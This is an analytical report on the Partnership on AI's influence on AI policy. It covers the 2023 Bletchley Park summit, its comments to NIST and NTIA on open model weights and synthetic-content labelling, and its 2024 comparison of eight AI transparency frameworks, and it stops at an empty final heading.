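# The Partnership on AI in EU, US and UK policymaking

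## What the Partnership on AI is, and its part in the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that brings technology companies together with civil society groups, universities and media organisations to agree on responsible ways to develop and use artificial intelligence. It publishes voluntary guidance for AI developers and presents it to governments. PAI took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in 2023. It has also sent comments to several US agencies and worked on the EU's AI Act.

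It is hard to establish whether PAI changed anything in those places, because most accounts of its influence come from PAI itself, and on many questions other organisations were asking governments for much the same thing. It helps to know first who pays for PAI and who has a say in it.

### Who founded, funds and steers it

Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that formed PAI in September 2016, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). By 2020, more than half of PAI's member organisations, which it calls Partners, were non-profit, civic or human rights groups. According to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024*, PAI had 128 Partners in 16 countries at the end of 2024, and its funding came from charitable contributions by philanthropies and companies.

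PAI's staff write its policy papers and organise the meetings around them. In 2024 they gave 23 briefings to policymakers, and 18 government participants from eight countries came to PAI's Policy Forum in New York. Partnership on AI's *Public Policy* page lists the 21 members of its Policy Steering Committee. Microsoft, Apple, IBM, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase each have someone on the committee, as do civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society and WITNESS. A few members come from bodies that shape rules directly, including a deputy division head at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and someone who works at CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. The page gives names and job titles but doesn't explain what the committee approves or how it settles disagreements, so it is more useful for identifying whom PAI listens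 to than who makes the decisions.

On the same page, PAI describes itself as "a non-profit, not a trade group or advocacy organization". Trade groups represent their members' commercial interests and advocacy groups campaign for causes, whereas PAI presents its role as providing evidence and a place to talk. Its submissions carry a similar disclaimer. For example, PAI wrote in its 2024 response to a US agency's call for comments on open models that the contents were "not intended to reflect the view of any particular Partner organization".

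The disclaimer suits everyone inside PAI because it leaves Partners free to disagree. Microsoft can sit on the committee and still file different comments of its own, and a human rights group can remain a Partner without endorsing a line it dislikes. But outsiders cannot tell which Partners pushed for a sentence and which objected to it. VentureBeat noted in 2020 that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its position papers. The line between informing and advocating is also not very firm, since the response with the disclaimer urged the agency to promote PAI's own guidance.

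The larger objection is that companies that AI rules would bind help fund and steer PAI. In 2023 a Meta vice president was vice-chair of its board, and people from IBM and Intel had seats. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton joined in 2024, but so did people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Ford Foundation. Corporate funding and board seats do not amount to control, but an organisation that works by consensus tends to stay silent where its members disagree, and silence on regulation is usually worse for a group campaigning for a rule than for a company.

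### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 over roughly this problem, after about a year as a Partner. It wrote in its resignation letter that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It had joined hoping to affect corporate behaviour, but it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

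Access Now also complained in the letter about the substance of PAI's work. It wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI's publications could never match that position. This was understandable, because PAI's members were divided over facial recognition. As VentureBeat pointed out, members Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known sellers, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members, had led or supported bans on it. PAI had published an educational resource on the technology but taken no position on its use.

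Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said there was already evidence of "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge on detecting deepfakes. On facial recognition, PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact.

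This answers the complaint about pace better than the complaint about substance. Lyons also said PAI's work on fairness and transparency had changed how companies handled those problems, but declined to name the participants, so outsiders can't check the claim. In PAI's favour, it had opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, which shows that it could take a firm position on a disputed technology. Not every campaigning group drew Access Now's conclusion, given that a senior ACLU figure later joined the board. Lyons left at the end of January 2021 and Rebecca Finlay became acting head, as Lyons and Horvitz announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. Finlay was chief executive by the time of the UK summit.

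### The Model Deployment Guidance

PAI's later submissions draw on its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment (the Model Deployment Guidance) more than on any other document. Foundation models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. Partnership on AI (2023) announced the Guidance in London on 24 October 2023 and opened it for public comment. Since April, it had consulted people affiliated with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and with research bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute.

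*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published by the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2023, contains 22 voluntary guidelines. The guidelines range from scanning for new risks to treating the workers who label data responsibly. Five concern research and development, six the period before deployment, four the period after it, and seven the effects on society at any stage. Most come with "baseline" practices, which PAI suggests as a minimum, and "recommended" ones that go further.

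A model provider does not simply work through all 22. The web version, Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, generates a list from the provider's answers to a few questions, the first of which is how capable the model is. There are three classes:

- Specialized Narrow Purpose: models for one well-defined task with little potential for harm, such as music generation.
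- Advanced Narrow and General Purpose: chatbots, image and code generators, and also narrower models in high-consequence fields such as biology.
- Paradigm-shifting or Frontier: general-purpose models that go significantly beyond the current state of the art.

PAI says a provider whose model fits no single class should choose the higher one. It sets no compute threshold (a fixed amount of training computation above which a model counts as frontier). Instead, it lists signs to look for, such as a breakthrough in the scale of training, or an interface through which the model can execute commands in the real world. Agents that execute commands are now ordinary commercial products, so the last sign applies to far more models than it did in 2023.

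The provider then states which of four types of release it plans. Under Open Access, the public can obtain at least the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Under Restricted API and Hosted Access, users reach the model only through an interface the provider controls. Under Closed Development, only staff and a few outside testers have access. A Research Release shares a demonstration or an experimental model that would need much more work before commercial use. The provider also states whether the release is a major update to an existing model, in which case PAI recommends going back over the guidelines.

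Suppose a company has trained a chatbot model in the middle, Advanced class. It considers publishing the weights, and then considers offering the same model only through its own interface. Many guidelines stay the same, including outside evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and incident reporting. The baseline practices differ where control over the model matters:

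| Guideline | Open release | Restricted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Run the usual safety tests, and also test whether others could undo the safety features by further training | Run the usual safety tests |
| Safeguards | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses; build in safety features that are hard to remove | Publish and enforce terms of use; verify users; limit request rates; filter content |
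| Monitoring | Follow public feedback, for example on GitHub and forums | Monitor the deployed model continuously for misuse and other problems |
| Decommissioning | Stop hosting the model or change its licence | Restrict, suspend or retire the model |

The items in the left-hand column are weaker after release, as PAI admits in a note, because the original developer in effect cannot shut down what others build with the weights once they are released. The open provider therefore has to do more of its safety work beforehand.

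If the same company judged its model to be frontier, PAI would offer it no checklist for an open release. PAI advises providers of frontier models to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", and adds that open release may become viable later if they can demonstrate adequate safeguards. If the company released the model behind a restricted interface, all 22 guidelines would apply instead of 19. The three extra ones are to develop and release in small, tested steps, to write a "pre-systems card" that discloses testing and risk plans before development starts, and to disclose severe risks to the labour market.

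The advice on frontier models was cautious, but in 2023 it required very little of the participating companies. PAI's own examples put GPT-4, Claude and Meta's openly released Llama in the Advanced class, which has a separate checklist for open release. Its only example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models", and it named no product. This is consistent with the worry about corporate influence but doesn't prove it, since a framework meant to anticipate future systems would look much the same. People outside the industry also praised the framework. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of one of PAI's steering committees, called it a critical contribution, while insisting that already documented harms urgently needed regulation.

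After the comment period, PAI turned to what happens once a developer has released a model's weights. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) spreads responsibility for open models along the value chain, with separate duties for the companies that adapt a model, the sites that host it and the developers who build applications on it. The guidance acknowledges that some of these measures are weak. Nobody can yet embed a watermark in a language model's weights. Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce and may push users towards models with fewer restrictions. A hosting site that reviews every model before upload might become a publisher.

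Much of the Guidance is about documentation, meaning recorded information about a model, its data, its tests and its limits. PAI has a separate project, ABOUT ML, which promotes standard ways of documenting machine-learning systems, and in 2024 it published three reports on pilot studies. PAI has also begun to check what developers disclose. For its 2026 Transparency Report, it reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure 13 organisations' progress in documenting their models' impacts.

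### Three grades of evidence

Before the first case, it is worth fixing what would count as influence. The evidence comes in three grades.

1. Participation: PAI took part. It filed comments, joined a committee or had a seat at a meeting. This shows access and no more.
2. Match: the final text contains what PAI asked for. A match is worth something when the request was specific and unusual, and very little when half the field was making it.
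3. Attribution: the institution credits PAI, or the drafting record shows that a passage came from PAI. Even here the details matter, because a footnote may support a central decision or a passing remark.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on the risks particular to "frontier AI", the most powerful systems. In September the government had published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of what safe AI could do for the public good. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The attending countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks and opportunities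 of AI and backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of them also agreed with the leading companies on a plan for governments to test new models before release.

UK government records confirm independently that PAI took part in the summit. The attendance list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes PAI under academia and civil society. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's eight roundtables, lists Finlay as chair of the sixth, on what national policymakers should do about the risks and opportunities of AI. (It misprints her organisation's name as "Partnership of AI".) Ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK chaired three of the other roundtables, so this was a prominent role.

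According to the summary of Finlay's roundtable, regulation and innovation should go together, governments should address existing risks as well as emerging ones, and shared standards would help national systems work together. Finlay gives a similar account in Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, writing that the group recognised a need to avoid "binary choices" between regulation and innovation, and between current and future harms. These are also PAI's themes, but the match proves little, because the government discussed the points with each chair before publishing them, so Finlay had some input into the text, and it published them expressly as a record of the discussion, not as UK policy.

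PAI had released the Guidance eight days earlier, also in London, and the headline of its press release presented it as help for AI governance ahead of the summit. PAI's own schedule may partly explain the October release, though. In *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, PAI had already promised a first version for that month, under the earlier name "Shared Protocols".

There is little sign that the summit used PAI's Guidance. In describing the debate about what developers should do, the chair's summary cites the UK's own paper on emerging safety processes and the safety policies of seven companies, all published on 27 October, but not the Guidance. Five of the seven companies had links to people PAI consulted, so some ideas may have reached the summit through them, but this is a guess. One of the other roundtables came close to PAI's reasoning on staged release when it warned that nobody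 can withdraw a dangerous open model once it is out, but this is a fact about published weights that participants could have known without PAI.

### The argument over who was invited

Civil society groups meanwhile criticised the guest list. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, announced an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, from more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories included trade union federations, Amnesty International and Access Now, which had left PAI three years earlier. They called the summit a "closed door event" and said it focused too much on speculative risks from systems built by the corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. They also said it marginalised the people AI already affected, such as workers fired by an algorithm.

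Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, had explained that there would be only around 100 places and that companies would get in only if they were "building the most powerful models" (UKTN, 2023). The aim was to scrutinise those companies. The attendance list supports part of the organisers' case and part of their critics'. It has 46 entries under academia and civil society and about 40 under companies and related bodies, so companies did not dominate by number. But a large share of the 46 are universities and research institutes, and none is a trade union.

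Some attendees were unhappy too. On the first day, twelve signatories issued a statement, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) reproduces. They wanted "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures", and wrote that companies must not assess their own work. The signatories included Marietje Schaake, who, like Finlay, had chaired a roundtable. Two others, Alondra Nelson and the Center for Democracy & Technology, are connected to PAI through its Policy Steering Committee, whose members include Nelson and the center's chief executive.

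PAI did not sign. Signing would have been awkward, because it had just published a set of voluntary measures written in consultation with the companies in question. Finlay's account is much milder. Finlay praises the "remarkable civil society contingent" and the government's hard work, remarks that such gatherings always bring to mind "who is not in the room", and welcomes the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit in which PAI was a partner. Finlay did promise to work for "substantive multistakeholder dialogue, oversight and rigor" in carrying out the summit's commitments. An organisation involved with both Meta and the ACLU probably has to talk this way, so PAI held one of the few civil society seats without making the demand that many other civil society groups cared about most.

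There is little record of PAI's work in the UK beyond the summit. The UK government received 409 responses when it consulted on its AI white paper, its main plan for regulation. PAI's policy page does not list that consultation, but the list is short and leans towards US and international bodies, so PAI may still have responded. The page names France's later AI Action Summit without describing what PAI did there, and it does not name the South Korean summit held between the two. The evidence that PAI took part in the French summit is therefore its own statement, whereas the UK government recorded its participation at Bletchley Park.

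## Comments to US agencies and the AI Safety Institute Consortium

PAI has dealt with the US government mostly in writing. Between 2021 and 2025 it filed at least ten submissions with US agencies, according to its *Policy Submission* page and a later PAI list. They cover subjects including campaign advertising, commercial surveillance and research funding. Four concern the general rules and research priorities for AI.

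### How a request for comment works

A US agency that wants outside views usually publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The agency asks questions or attaches a draft, sets a deadline, and accepts replies from anyone. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, invited comments on several AI drafts until 2 June 2024 and warned that it might not consider late ones (Federal Register, 2024). NIST then published a list of who had replied, which for one draft includes Adobe, record industry associations and private individuals.

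An agency making a binding rule has to respond to the significant comments it receives. It has no such duty when it is collecting material for a report or for voluntary guidance, as the agencies were in all four of PAI's cases. It can use an idea without crediting the source, or ignore a good one without explaining why, so a comment's influence may be impossible to trace.

### The AI Incident Database

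In January 2021, Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Submits Response to NIST's Request for Information*. That July, NIST asked which existing tools and standards it should consider. Partnership on AI (2021) replied in August, mostly describing its work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. It also cited its recommendations on publishing risky research and its documentation project, ABOUT ML.

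Anyone can submit a report, such as a news article about a harmful system. The database indexes the incident so that developers can search for failures of systems like their own. One incident can have several reports attached, because witnesses and journalists often disagree about the cause or the scale of the damage. By August 2021, the database held reports from about 1,199 authors or sources.

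Expert organisations can each add their own classification system to the database, which has no single official one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had developed one that covered safety, fairness, industry, location, timing and cost, among other attributes. One of its annotators classified each incident, a second reviewed the work, and members of the public could report mistakes.

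PAI's model for this was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. It said deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of this practice. It also cited the shared catalogue of computer security flaws, which gives each flaw a standard identifier.

NIST had listed the attributes it wanted the framework to have, and PAI matched the database to seven of them:

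- an open, consensus-driven process with regular updates
- common definitions
- plain language
- adaptability to different organisations, technologies and sectors
- a voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive approach
- consistency with other approaches to managing AI risk
- being a "living document"

Some of these matches are weak. PAI acknowledged that people seldom agree about an incident, and it presented the lack of a single classification as a strength, which is hard to reconcile with common definitions. The mismatch arises because NIST's attributes describe a framework, while PAI was offering a source of evidence for people using one. The database fits better as a "living document", since it grows with every new report.

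NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. PAI's letter is good evidence that PAI took part before NIST had a draft. But PAI asked for little that NIST could visibly accept or reject, so the letter doesn't show much else.

### Executive Order 14110 and the argument about open models

The 2024 requests were more specific, and most of them came from Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.5 called for a report, to which NIST contributed, on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content. Section 4.6 directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and report to the president. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after both agencies had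 published their reports.

NTIA asked for comments on open models in February 2024, and the Partnership on AI replied in March. It argued that all foundation models carry risks, so developers should take precautions with all of them, open or closed. It said these precautions should be proportionate to the risk and based on the best available evidence. It concluded that the government should base any special restrictions on open models only on their marginal risk, the risk they pose beyond that of closed models.

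Suppose an open model can write convincing phishing emails. If criminals can get equally good emails from a closed chatbot, the emails are a reason to worry about both models, not just the open one. But the closed chatbot's developer may be able to detect the criminals and cut them off, which nobody can do to people who run the open model's weights on their own computers. The marginal risk is the extra harm those people can do as a result.

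This position is in some tension with PAI's advice on frontier models. In the same comment, PAI repeated its advice that companies start with restricted access, because releases are irreversible and hard to monitor and dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. PAI thus advised companies not to open frontier models without evidence of adequate safeguards, while telling the government not to restrict open models without evidence of extra risk.

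PAI saw no contradiction, because in both cases the precautions depend on the risk. Voluntary guidance can also reasonably ask more of companies than regulation does, since a mistaken ban also does harm and is hard to reverse. But PAI's more cautious advice then works only if companies choose to follow it, and the company most eager to publish its weights is the least likely to do so.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took the opposing position. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The two organisations disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Waiting for proof of marginal risk may mean acting too late if a release could do serious damage and nobody can reverse it, but a restriction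 would have deprived researchers and small companies of a useful model for no benefit if the danger never appears.

### What NTIA decided

NTIA received 332 comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, its July 2024 report, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and also too little to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government meanwhile collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks grew. NTIA acknowledged that its judgement about the models of mid-2024 gave relatively little insight into later ones. It also conceded the sceptics' main point, that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models.

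PAI's four recommendations fared as follows:

| PAI's request | NTIA's action |
|---|---|
| Consult widely and give every sector an equal chance to contribute | Invited public comments and held two public events |
| Promote voluntary frameworks such as PAI's Guidance | Noted that several developers already had their own frameworks, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| Restrict foundation models of any kind only where necessary and proportionate | Recommended standards for audits and transparency, compulsory if appropriate |
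| Restrict open models specially only for marginal risk | Analysed marginal risk and recommended no restrictions for now |

PAI shared the apparent success in the last row with other commenters. NTIA quoted PAI's sentence on marginal risk in an endnote supporting its remark that commenters generally agreed on the approach. The endnote also cited 16 other comments, including those from Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes a submission in which scholars from Stanford and elsewhere also urged policymakers to consider marginal risk. PAI's section on marginal risk linked to a paper hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

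The details of NTIA's definition also suggest that PAI was not its source. PAI compared open models with closed ones. NTIA did too, but it also required the risk to exceed that of other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models, and that of open models already in circulation. The comparison with search engines appears in another comment that NTIA quoted, from the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, so they have a better claim than PAI to credit for the definition.

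NTIA quoted PAI in one other endnote, on the drawbacks of openness. It used PAI's observation that releases are irreversible and hard to monitor to support its own undisputed statement that developers cannot take weights back.

The second row is more informative because PAI's request there was specific to PAI. When NTIA discussed voluntary frameworks, it cited two companies' policies instead of the Guidance. The Center for AI Policy did not prevail on restrictions, but NTIA's main recommendation reflected the Center's call for better monitoring. None of PAI's four requests was for government monitoring.

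### Listening sessions and the Senate roadmap

PAI also hosted two listening sessions in March 2024 at which its community spoke to NIST about the executive order, according to PAI's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation*. The sessions may have mattered more than the written comments, since officials could ask questions and hear companies and their critics disagree. They are also harder to assess, because the account comes from PAI and does not describe what NIST learned from them.

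In a May 2024 blog post, PAI criticised the Senate over a roadmap for AI policy that a bipartisan working group of senators had just published. The roadmap followed nine forums with witnesses from industry and elsewhere, and called for billions of dollars for innovation. PAI complained that it still put innovation, industry's priority, first, and asked why it was out of line with civil society's priorities. More than a dozen civil society groups had responded to the roadmap with a "Shadow Report" demanding swift legislation on matters such as racial justice and surveillance.

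This was blunter than anything Finlay had written about Bletchley Park. In the same post, PAI said that Finlay had been one of only a few civil society voices there. Even so, PAI called for a better process, in which policymakers would bring in more kinds of expertise and start from existing frameworks such as its own. It did not propose a bill for the Senate to pass.

### Labels, watermarks and metadata

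PAI's next submission, its most technical, commented on NIST's draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as AI 100-4. The draft, published in April 2024, covered ways to show where images, video, audio and text come from. It distinguished direct disclosure, which people can see or hear, from indirect disclosure, which machines detect. A label saying that AI made a picture is direct, while metadata (information about the file stored with it) and invisible watermarks in the pixels are indirect.

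The two often work together. An image generator might add a watermark and attach metadata with a cryptographic signature, which lets others check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. When a user posts the picture on a social network, the network's software reads these signals and displays a label. If someone has removed the metadata and the software cannot find the watermark, no label appears. Viewers may then trust the picture more than they would if no pictures were labeled. PAI had raised this danger in its May blog post.

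The Partnership on AI made eight recommendations to NIST:

1. Use the terms direct and indirect disclosure consistently.
2. Explain the difference in the draft's main diagram.
3. Give cryptographically signed metadata its own, more detailed section.
4. Break down the types of metadata and the privacy, security and other issues that each raises.
5. Say more about the social problems around indirect disclosure, and which other agencies could help with them.
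6. Identify questions for further research, working with NIST's new programme on the social effects of AI where appropriate.
7. Expand the discussion of trustworthiness, for example by comparing labels with tools such as community notes.
8. Cover ways for people to show that they are human without giving up their privacy.

Most of these follow from the idea that a watermark is only useful if it helps people understand what they are looking at. PAI wanted NIST to test whether people understand a label that shows AI was involved but not who made the content, and to find out how much of the content in circulation carries a forged label. An engineer would not learn either of these things by building a watermark that cannot be removed.

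The AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, announced the final version on 20 November 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. The terms direct and indirect disclosure were already in the draft, so their use in the final version is not evidence that PAI's comments worked. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) had praised the draft for its thorough treatment of both kinds of labelling. PAI's eighth recommendation is a better test of its influence, because it asked NIST to go beyond identifying synthetic content and was the least likely to come from NIST's own outline.

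PAI may have had more effect before the draft existed. It had answered an earlier NIST request in February 2024 and convened a listening session on the topic, and it noted that NIST's terminology "mirrors the language PAI has used". The timing is consistent with PAI having influenced the draft, but the similar wording could also come from a vocabulary that specialists already shared.

### The change of administration

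In its fourth submission, the Partnership on AI (PAI) defended existing work more than it proposed new rules. The Trump administration had asked for ideas for a new national plan for AI research and development. In its reply, posted in June 2025, PAI urged the government to keep all nine strategies of the 2023 plan. They include research on AI's ethical and social effects, on safety and security, and on standards for measuring AI systems. PAI also wanted to add AI agents, open models, job quality and the compatibility of different countries' rules.

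PAI repeated familiar priorities but changed its reasons to suit the audience. It argued that research on social effects builds trust, that trust drives adoption, and that adoption is the key to American competitiveness. It also argued that international cooperation would keep authoritarian states from filling a gap in leadership. PAI stressed that the earlier plans had support from both parties, since the first Trump administration had issued the 2019 plan.

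PAI's comments included criticism of industry that its corporate funders might not have welcomed. It wrote that companies are often under immense pressure from shareholders to launch products quickly, that industry therefore has too little incentive to test its systems thoroughly, and that public money should fill the gap. PAI also had an interest of its own, since it asked the government to favour research proposals that involve several sectors, which is the kind of work PAI does.

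It also asked for continued support for the US AI Safety Institute and its consortium. The Biden administration had announced the institute during the Bletchley summit and gave it the job of testing advanced models and writing guidance on their safety. The Commerce Department launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Members were to help with guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking synthetic content. PAI was a member and its work on labelling was well suited to the watermarking guidelines, but membership of such a large body shows only that it took part.

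In early June 2025, days before PAI posted its submission, the Commerce Department changed the AI Safety Institute from the form PAI had defended and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre would continue the model testing that PAI valued, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would serve as industry's main contact in the government. As for the nine strategies, the White House still described the new research plan as forthcoming in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

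PAI's website does not reliably show whether it has filed anything with US agencies since then. The research plan is the latest US submission on its 2025 list, but the 2026 version omits it and ends at June 2024.

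## The 2024 comparison of eight policy frameworks on AI transparency

PAI studied how well different countries' AI rules fit together before it asked the US government to do so in 2025. In October 2024, *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, by PAI staff members Howell and Ifayemi, compared the documentation requirements for foundation model developers in eight policy frameworks. It examined whether a developer could easily meet all the requirements and what might cause them to diverge later.

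PAI read the frameworks, consulted experts from its Partners and wider contacts, and tested its early conclusions at an online workshop in August 2024. PAI's Policy Steering Committee guided the plan, but the conclusions are PAI's own.

### Policy interoperability

Policy interoperability is the degree to which different frameworks are consistent, so that complying with one helps a developer comply with another. Howell and Ifayemi describe it as a spectrum. At one end, two frameworks have identical requirements, and at the other, they contradict each other, so nobody can follow both. In between, a developer can follow both but only with extra work, such as running two sets of tests or obtaining two certificates. They expected most real problems to fall in this middle range. They didn't think identical rules everywhere were a reasonable goal, because countries have legitimate reasons to regulate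 differently.

PAI focused the comparison on documentation because many other safeguards depend on it. A company that builds medical software on someone else's model usually can't inspect how the model works, so it needs the developer to explain what the model can and cannot do. Auditors need the test results, and regulators need information they can compare across models. Some formats were already common, such as the model card, a short summary of a model's uses, tests and limits, but developers filled them in very differently. Above all, the people PAI consulted wanted a standard way to describe training data. This is hard because the datasets are enormous and privacy and copyright law may affect what a developer can disclose.

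Countries can also agree on documentation fairly easily. Even if they disagree about which risks are acceptable, they can agree that developers should write down what they tested, so shared documentation rules would not mean that countries agree on what models may do.

### The eight frameworks

| Framework | Does it bind developers? | What developers should document or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Technical details, guidance for companies building on the model, a public summary of training data, serious incidents |
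| US Executive Order 14110 | Partly | Powerful models and their red-teaming results, to the Commerce Department |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | No | Risks, limits, tests, data policies and incidents, among much else |
| UK AI white paper and follow-up | No | Key decisions over a system's life |
| G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct | No | Technical details, transparency reports, instructions for use, incidents |
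| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No | Capabilities, limits, risk assessments and risk thresholds |
| OECD AI Principles | No | "Meaningful information" about data and the logic behind outputs |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Not directly | Whatever the states that join it require |

The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that join it and leaves them to make rules for developers. Of the other seven frameworks, only the EU AI Act set out detailed binding rules.

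The UK had no general AI law. Its 2023 white paper offered five principles based on the OECD's and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested advanced models, but it had no power to demand access to them. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would legislate for the most powerful models and establish the institute in law.

### The EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Code

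Howell and Ifayemi paid most attention to the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct because both named specific documents and were due to become more detailed. The G7 agreed on the Code in 2023 for developers of the most advanced AI systems. By the time of PAI's comparison, 52 countries and the EU had joined a group of "friends" of the process that produced it.

Both frameworks call for technical documentation. The Act lists the required contents, including information about training and testing, whereas the Code calls for regular updates but doesn't specify the contents. The Act requires a public summary of training data. The Code calls for developers to document their datasets but doesn't require them to publish the documentation or use a standard format. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities.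 The Code recommends keeping appropriate records of incidents and working towards reporting them, but doesn't specify who should receive the reports.

A developer that does what the Act requires on these three points has probably done most of what the Code recommends. That could have changed as the two documents became more detailed. For instance, the Code recommends "transparency reports" but describes their contents only vaguely. If the G7 had settled on report headings that did not match the EU's forms, a developer would have had to describe the same model twice.

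### No conflict yet

Howell and Ifayemi concluded that the documentation requirements were "not in conflict just yet". The frameworks largely agreed that documentation should cover a model's architecture, training data, capabilities, tests and appropriate uses. But they contained little about what each document should look like or include.

The lack of conflict between the frameworks is a weaker result than it sounds, because it owed a lot to vague requirements, which can hardly contradict each other. Howell and Ifayemi acknowledged this and expected inconsistencies to become possible as the EU, the G7 and US agencies added detail. Some of the people they consulted already saw conflicts with other laws. For example, a duty to document personal data in a training set might clash with privacy rules that require companies to hold as little of it as possible. Others disagreed, and the comparison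 did not cover those laws.

Three months earlier, *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024) had found that national rules on AI transparency already diverged, even where governments shared the same worries, such as people mistaking an AI for a human. This is compatible with PAI's finding, because rules can differ without contradicting each other. But Howell and Ifayemi place differing rules in the middle of their spectrum, so PAI's fairly reassuring answer depends partly on which rules it chose to compare.

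### Two compute thresholds

The EU and US frameworks already differed clearly on which models are powerful enough to need extra rules. Both used thresholds for training compute. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs). Executive Order 14110 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would use five times the EU's threshold and half the American one. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission and take on the Act's extra duties, including incident reports, but would not have to report the model to the Commerce Department under the order's initial threshold.

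The US rule was stricter than the EU's for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOPs for these models, so one trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOPs would be above the US threshold but far below the EU's.

The rules don't contradict each other in either case, since a company can obey whichever applies, but one government gets information about a model and the other doesn't. The underlying definitions also differed. The order covered serious risks to security, public health and safety, such as help with making weapons, while the Act also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Howell and Ifayemi feared that the thresholds would diverge further as each government revised its own. They also noted that experts dispute whether compute is a good measure of risk, so even a shared threshold could be wrong.

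### What PAI recommended

The recommendations fall into five groups:

1. Governments and the EU should cooperate on thresholds for extra rules, and support the OECD's work on them.
2. The G7 should add detail to the Hiroshima Code during Canada's presidency in 2025, and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice should make compatibility with other frameworks a key objective.
3. Standards bodies should give priority to common formats for documents such as datasheets, which describe datasets. Governments and companies should help civil society and the Global South to take part.
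4. International research programmes should give priority to work that supports those formats.
5. Governments should continue international scientific reporting on AI, give their safety institutes enough money and powers, and expand the network that links them.

The boldest idea, in the second group, was that the G7 could develop its Code until it qualified as a Code of Practice under the EU AI Act, so that developers could comply with both by following one. In the fifth group, PAI raised the possibility of safety institutes one day accepting each other's test results. Each institute would first have to trust the others' methods and access to models, and the US and UK institutes could test a model only if its developer agreed.

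PAI also warned against aligning on a "lowest common denominator". The easiest way to make the eight frameworks consistent would be to keep only the requirements they already share, which are very few. PAI wanted governments to agree on good practice first and then align their frameworks with it.

### Who chose the rules, and who gains

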